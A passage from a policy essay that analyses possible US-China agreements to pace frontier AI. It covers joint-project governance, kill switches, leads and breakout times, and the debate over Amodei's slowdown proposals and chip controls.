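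China could join the project and buy shares, but even if it bought all 23 per cent on sale, the founders would hold 67 per cent, just enough to outvote it on major decisions. If it stayed outside in good standing, it would have to give up training frontier models. If every country qualified for free shares, China would get only about 0.9 per cent. The project could still keep America from dominating its own allies, but it would reassure China only if China believed promises from a group that might soon be strong enough to break them.

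### Common protection against theft

A third country could catch up unnoticed by stealing a frontier model and improving it on its own chips. To prevent this, the United States and China could agree on minimum security standards for their most advanced models and warn each other about break-ins. These measures would matter most if the two countries also agreed to limit development, because a thief outside the agreement could keep improving a model after its owners had stopped.

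Between the two powers, however, better security can increase the leader's advantage, because theft helps to keep it small. Scher and Thiergart point out that America might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. Beijing would see this as a path to American dominance, and a country with no hope of copying its rival may be more tempted to attack. Shared protection of models is therefore much safer if it comes with limits on what their owners may build.

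Each power would also be cooperating with the state whose spies are most likely to steal from it. They could exchange standards and warnings without describing their own defences, but a dishonest partner could learn even from a warning which of its break-ins the other side had noticed. The standards would also have to keep rising as attackers become more capable. Scher and Thiergart write that today's most capable state operations might have the capability of 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, while future ones might use 100,000 AI systems close to or better than human experts.

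A joint project's technology would be harder to protect in some ways, because more members would give thieves more targets, although countries inside the project would have less reason to steal from it. In a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader doubted that a multilateral project could stop its technology from spreading, and thought this might be enough to make the project undesirable.

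### When the country behind monitors the leader

An agreement could place most of its limits on one side. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical future in which an American company working with the government has built AI that can do almost all remote work. America has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and no other country has stolen the system. China fears that America will use it to develop superintelligence and threatens war if the work continues. To avoid a war, the two governments agree that America will develop AI slowly and let China check that it is doing so. China has few chips, so it faces little monitoring. It might also receive the previous generation of AI models or a share of America's economic growth.

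This would directly protect the country that is behind, but the leader needs a reason to accept. Let v be what America expects to gain by going at full speed instead of slowly, w the chance that China goes to war if America refuses, and L America's loss from that war. If signing removes the threat, America should sign when wL is greater than v. If L is ten times v, that means signing when the chance of war is above 10 per cent. Fear of losing control of its own AI would lower v, and if it halved v, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent.

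If America signs an agreement only because China threatens war, the agreement depends on that threat, and America might speed up again once the threat faded. A leading country worried about losing control would have its own reason to slow down. It might even welcome foreign monitors, because they could confirm that it was not preparing to dominate anyone. But a leading country would refuse to sign if it thought that its chips and security would keep it safely ahead and that China was bluffing.

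The deal would also become riskier for America over time. Suppose China starts with a tenth as many chips as America and doubles its stock every year, while America's stays the same. China would catch up in a little over three years. America could ask for a clause that brings Chinese sites under the same monitoring once China has a quarter as many chips as America, which at that rate would take about 16 months. But China could accept the clause and then hide its new chips, so America would need some way to count them from the start.

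### If a party leaves with its chips and staff

Treaties usually allow their members to leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, while Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters. A government leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse to comply. How far ahead it could get depends on what the other members have kept. The restart times in the first two rows of the table are illustrative.

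| What the parties have kept | Departing country restarts after | Others restart after | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has chips and staff | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months |
| Only the departing country has them | 1 month | 36 months | 35 months |
| Nobody has chips or factories to make them | A decade or more | A similar time | Small, if the others notice |

The last row uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if the chips and their supply chain were eliminated. They chose to let countries keep monitored chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they accept that this makes a quick breakout easier.

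The worst case is that only one side disarms. An agreement should therefore let both sides keep similar reserves, and require each to give up chips only if the other gives up an equal amount. If one side then left the agreement, the race would restart with neither side far ahead. Even so, if AI had made research three times as fast, a three-month head start would be worth nine months of ordinary progress.

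A country that leaves the agreement would keep its engineers' knowledge, and after several years it may also have learned a good deal about its rival's laboratories. Losing its share of the agreement's benefits would be a weak penalty if it expected to dominate everyone soon. Chips that need regular permission from both sides to keep running would hold it back for longer, provided its engineers could not remove that restriction.

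A country that leaves the agreement openly at least gives the others a clear warning, unlike one that cheats in secret. But its exit would also be dangerous, because the others would know what it intended and might think they had only weeks to stop it. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a rival has a secret project and the risk of ending the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. An honest government might therefore leave because it wrongly suspected the other side of cheating.

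### If the host seizes a joint project

Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's computers would be in America. If the project hired an American company to develop the AI, most of the staff would probably be there too. An American government might take over the project once the AI was powerful enough to be worth angering America's allies.

Voting rules would not prevent this. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for enforcement, so America could use its 52 per cent to block any action against itself. If companies, which could buy shares but not vote, bought the whole 23 per cent on offer and only the remaining shares counted, America would have 52 votes out of 77, just over two-thirds. With that majority, it could make even major decisions alone, because the draft treaty omits a rule in Forethought's main proposal that two-thirds of the founders must agree to them.

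The physical safeguards are stronger. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Splitting the weights would also help against theft. If a spy agency had a 20 per cent chance of stealing from each founder, and the chances were independent, it would have a 0.3 per cent chance of getting the six parts it needed. If each founder held a complete copy, the agency would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one.

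But the project has to decrypt a model to use it, and a host that controlled the building might copy the model at that point or disconnect the kill switch beforehand. The other founders could shut down the half of the computers outside America, but America would keep the rest, the staff and perhaps the model. The switch also creates a risk of wrongful shutdowns. If any founder could use it alone, and each had a 2 per cent chance per year of misusing it or letting hackers use it, a wrongful shutdown would happen about one year in six.

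The founders could limit the host's gains by giving every member a complete copy of the previous model. A host that seized the newest model would then be only a generation ahead, but the older model would be much easier to steal. A smaller member that seized the computers on its territory would gain less than America would, since it would have only a fraction of the machines and one part of the weights. A faction inside the project could also try to take control, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* includes internal power grabs among the emergencies such a project should plan for.

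America's allies would be unlikely to go to war if America seized the computers of a shared AI project. But in a joint project between America and China, the partner that lost access might see a seizure as a bid for dominance, and it would know exactly where the computers were. Placing half of the computers in each country would protect both sides only if neither half could run the best model without the other.

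### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Chance of a rival's decisive advantage | Risk of war | If the rival acts in bad faith | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on both sides | Falls most if they start before AI automates research | Falls, because power shifts more slowly | Works if the other side detects cheating early and can restart | Secret work, or an exit after only one side has disarmed |
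| Early warning | Falls if there is time to respond | Falls with an agreed slowdown, but may rise without one | Works only for signs that outsiders can see | The warning comes too late or provokes an attack |
| Protection of nuclear forces | Falls, even if the rival wins the AI race | Falls, unless forces become easier to launch by accident | Physical protections work, but promises not to hack may not | Pressure below the level that would justify nuclear retaliation |
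| Shared benefits or a joint project | Falls if no member can run the best AI alone, but rises for countries outside | Falls between members, but may rise with excluded rivals | Benefits already delivered help, but promises do not | The winner stops paying, or the host seizes the project |
| Common protection against theft | Falls for third countries, but may rise for the leader | Unclear, because a country that cannot copy may attack | Weak, because each partner may be the other's main thief | AI-assisted spying, or a leader that uses its security to pull ahead |

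## Who gains from a slowdown, and whether both sides would sign

An agreement that makes two countries safer can still fail, because each government asks who will be ahead when the agreement ends. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1979 that a state that feels insecure asks which side will gain more, even when both would gain. Robert Powell later argued that this matters mainly when one side could use its extra gains to attack the other. If nuclear weapons continue to protect both America and China, either can accept an AI deal that benefits the other slightly more, but a government that expects a lead in AI to become decisive can't accept such a deal.

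Suppose an agreement would leave America L months ahead when it ends. Without one, America expects to be A months ahead, and China expects America to be C months ahead. For the sake of safety, America would give up x months of its lead, and China would accept being y months further behind. America signs if L is at least A − x, and China signs if L is at most C + y. Some value of L suits both only if

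x + y ≥ A − C

| Lead America expects (A) | Lead China expects (C) | America would give up (x) | China would accept (y) | Leads that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 1 month | 1 month | 6 to 8 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 4 months | 1 month | None |
| 9 months | 3 months | 4 months | 3 months | 5 to 6 months |

In the second row, both countries want a slowdown, but each expects to do so well without one that they cannot agree on terms. People in the industry do have conflicting expectations of this kind. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model in early 2027, Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese lab Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may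 fall behind* was reporting that China's lag could grow to nine months.

### What the companies propose

The best-known plan for a slowdown is from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies keep training models but take longer to make each one safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, and companies in democracies would agree on standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei's essay describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He considers an agreement on a global pause "unlikely", according to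 TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

American companies would not wait for China to agree, but they could slow down only as far as their lead allowed, because Amodei expects Chinese projects to overtake them if they slowed further. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would pursue this by restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, improving protection against model theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation.

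On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for an American law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones.
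- Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but proposes no figures.

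None of this would bind China. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety and praised the new incident channel. But he rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end its remote access to data centres. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that he backs three bills on this in Congress.

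Anthropic has begun applying some of these ideas to itself. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and plans to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in September that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to admit evaluators too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* finds Amodei's plan more detailed, and its limits more explicit, than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks a slowdown is not enough and wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

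### How much of its lead America would lose

Amodei's reasoning suggests that each month of American restraint gives China a month to catch up. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, disputes this. It estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese labs could not follow American work so closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Distillation is one form of drafting. Chinese labs also adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, buy training data after the price has fallen, and learn from published research and spies.

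The larger figure rests mainly on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give America a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about six and a half of those months. The remainder is close to the seven-month gap that Epoch AI measured, which gives the method some support. The ChinaTalk article estimates that drafting as a whole is worth slightly more than distillation alone. It also estimates that the real American lead is about two months longer than the measured one, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months.

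ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, America limits the computing power its companies use, or their use of AI to automate research. This shortens the lead by less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out at 3.25 months per doubling. The table applies that rate, assuming either that copying always takes 6.5 months off the lead or that it always cuts the lead in half.

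| Situation | American advantage in computing power | Lead without copying | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| America gives up half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| America gives up three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.3 months |
| America gives up half and China loses 45 per cent | 14.5 times | 12.5 months | 6 months | 6.3 months |

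ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would shrink the lead significantly but probably not eliminate it. The calculation gives the same result for moderate cuts. A very deep cut could erase the lead, especially if Chinese labs can copy from a slower leader as well as from a fast one.

In the other kind of slowdown, American labs keep building models but wait longer to release each one. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese labs also wait six months longer for something new to copy, so the gap may hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, it might even widen. But Chinese officials who feared American dominance would see fewer American models and would have to guess at what the labs were building in private. This kind of slowdown might therefore protect the American lead while making Beijing more nervous.

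By contrast, a complete American halt could let Chinese labs catch up, because they could keep copying the models that already existed. If China's computing power kept growing as before, catching up would take between 6.5 months, if copying stayed as useful as it is now, and 13 months, if the labs had to do all the work themselves. Scher and colleagues' estimate of about six months is at the pessimistic end of that range. Overtaking America would be harder, because Chinese labs would then have nobody to copy.

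### Testing the assumptions on chips and copying

China's access to AI chips is vulnerable. According to IFP's figures in Mint, remote access to foreign data centres provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI, and smuggled chips provide another fifth. New American rules have made remote access much harder, and Nvidia said on 30 November that it had begun to track where its chips are. Tencent's president has admitted that its model training will slow. Smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Z.ai are in more danger because they make no profit and need new models to attract investors.

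Yet if China lost all its rented and smuggled computing power, about 45 per cent of its total, it would fall back by only 2.8 months at the rate used in the table. The same calculation that shows a slowdown would set America back only a little also shows that chip controls are less powerful than they look. The Nvidia chips that China's largest companies have stockpiled would reduce the damage further, as would any data centres that middlemen find to rent in other countries.

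The evidence on copying is less solid. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. This shows that distillation can work, but matching a frontier model takes far more data. The article also reports the researcher Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. This may not be independent confirmation of ChinaTalk's figure, because Khan was working for IFP as recently as August. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio of 16 to 1 in computing power and a gap of six and a half months, so it also adds little separate evidence.

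American companies are also making it harder to copy their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. ChinaTalk says hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its programming skills, because customers can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes. Programming skills matter most for automating AI research.

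If the defences did work, they would weaken ChinaTalk's own argument, because an American slowdown slows China only as long as China depends on American models. If copying continues and America delays its progress by six months, its lead might stay near 6.5 months, and a second delay might reduce it only a little more. If copying ends, the lead grows to 13 months, but China no longer slows down when America does, so one six-month delay cuts the lead to seven months and a second cuts it to one. Amodei's plan would give America a larger lead, but each month of slowdown would reduce it by more than if copying continued.

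Cutting off American models could also make Chinese labs more original. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet paraphrased in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to "truly surpass" America. DeepSeek's founder warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower if it only imitated.

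### How large a lead would be enough

People who want a larger lead before they slow down rarely say how large. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policies that the answer was "the larger, the better". David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", a view that implies no lead is large enough to justify slowing down.

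Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. When tests show America ahead, people point to other Chinese strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, for example, but it cannot turn that power into AI without advanced chips. Some worry about Chinese researchers going home, but of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. She may underrate the value of caution, since DeepSeek surprised officials in 2025 and they cannot see secret projects. But if no evidence could satisfy them, a larger lead would not make them more willing to slow down.

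Under Amodei's waiting period, a company that produced two much more capable models a year and waited 90 days each time would lose at most six months a year. It would actually lose less, because other research would continue during the wait. Even at the full six months, a 6.5-month lead would last about 13 months if Chinese labs did not slow down at all, and more than two years if they slowed down half as much as the Americans. America could therefore try the rule for a year and then measure the gap again, without first deciding what lead would be permanently safe.

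Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, but they also want the government to develop verification technology and prepare for diplomacy (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). Those preparations matter because a lead that only gains time will eventually run out.

### Beijing's objections

To Beijing, the American proposals look like a plan to keep China second. Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, called the proposal in Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", preserve American dominance and exclude China from making global rules (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). This Chinese source supports the view of Jake Sullivan, an American, that Beijing suspects limits are a trap.

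A party newspaper can be harsher than the government's negotiators, and Xi has called for closer coordination on AI safety. China may therefore be willing to discuss shared dangers but not to accept limits while America is ahead and restricting China's access to chips. Amodei asks Beijing to cooperate while proposing export controls to cut off its supplies, so a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the slowdown is only about safety.

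Commercial motives add to the suspicion. When Anthropic called in June for a slowdown or temporary pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Measures against distillation would protect Anthropic's products as well as America's lead. These motives give Beijing a simple way to dismiss the safety argument, though they don't make it wrong.

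Rules on releasing models could also restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, if they required companies to withdraw dangerous models or add safeguards to them. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, and Xi endorsed open-source AI in a speech in July, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. These companies cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, whereas an American company can withdraw its model or add safeguards.

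The language of the proposals may matter too. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser writes that Amodei cannot expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". The writer cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but admits that the study did not cover leaders.

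A more serious problem is what would make China want a slowdown. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the researchers find that Subversion ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. In the opening example, this greater fear corresponds to a rise in y, the distance China would accept falling behind for the sake of safety.

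If that is right, evidence about dangerous AI could do more than chip controls to bring China to an agreement. Yet by the newspaper's count, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Trump's talk of total victory pushes China away from an agreement because it makes winning look more valuable.

### Pressure in return for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that America must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual slowdown. The most obvious way to throttle Chinese AI is to restrict trade in the chips it depends on. China would then have to choose between slowing down alongside America and racing with much less computing power.

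The threat works by changing what China expects to happen without a deal. Suppose, as in the opening example, that America expects to be nine months ahead and would give up four months of that lead, while China expects to be three months behind and would accept one more. No agreement suits both, because America wants a lead of at least five months and China would accept at most four. If the threat convinces China that it would otherwise be eight months behind, any lead from five to nine months would suit both. But if the same controls persuade American leaders that they will be 14 months ahead, they will insist on a lead of at least ten, which is more than China would accept.

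The threat also has to be conditional. If America tightens its controls whatever China does, as Amodei recommends, China gains nothing by agreeing to a slowdown. By late 2026 America had already restricted much of what it could threaten to restrict, so its best offer may be to relax existing controls. But China may concede less for this than Americans assume. Mint reports that China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that America is willing to sell, to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips.

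China could also retaliate. It dominates the processing of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and a trade dispute could end the AI dialogue because the same officials run both. The greater danger is that a threat to throttle Chinese AI is a threat to speed up China's decline, and rapid decline makes a preventive attack tempting. If chips became the main obstacle to Chinese AI, Taiwan's chip factories would also matter even more in a crisis. The pressure would be most dangerous if it worked so well that Chinese leaders thought they had only a few months to act.

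Each side would also worry about what the other would do after signing. China might fear that America would bring back the controls once Chinese labs had fallen behind, and America might fear that China would take the chips and then leave the agreement. They could reduce both risks by exchanging small concessions. For instance, America could release a batch of chips to monitored Chinese data centres each time inspectors confirmed that China was complying. At 3.25 months per doubling, chips that doubled China's computing power would cut the American lead by about three months. America would have to decide whether a verified Chinese slowdown was worth losing that time, and China would have to accept inspectors in return for chips it is trying to learn to do without.
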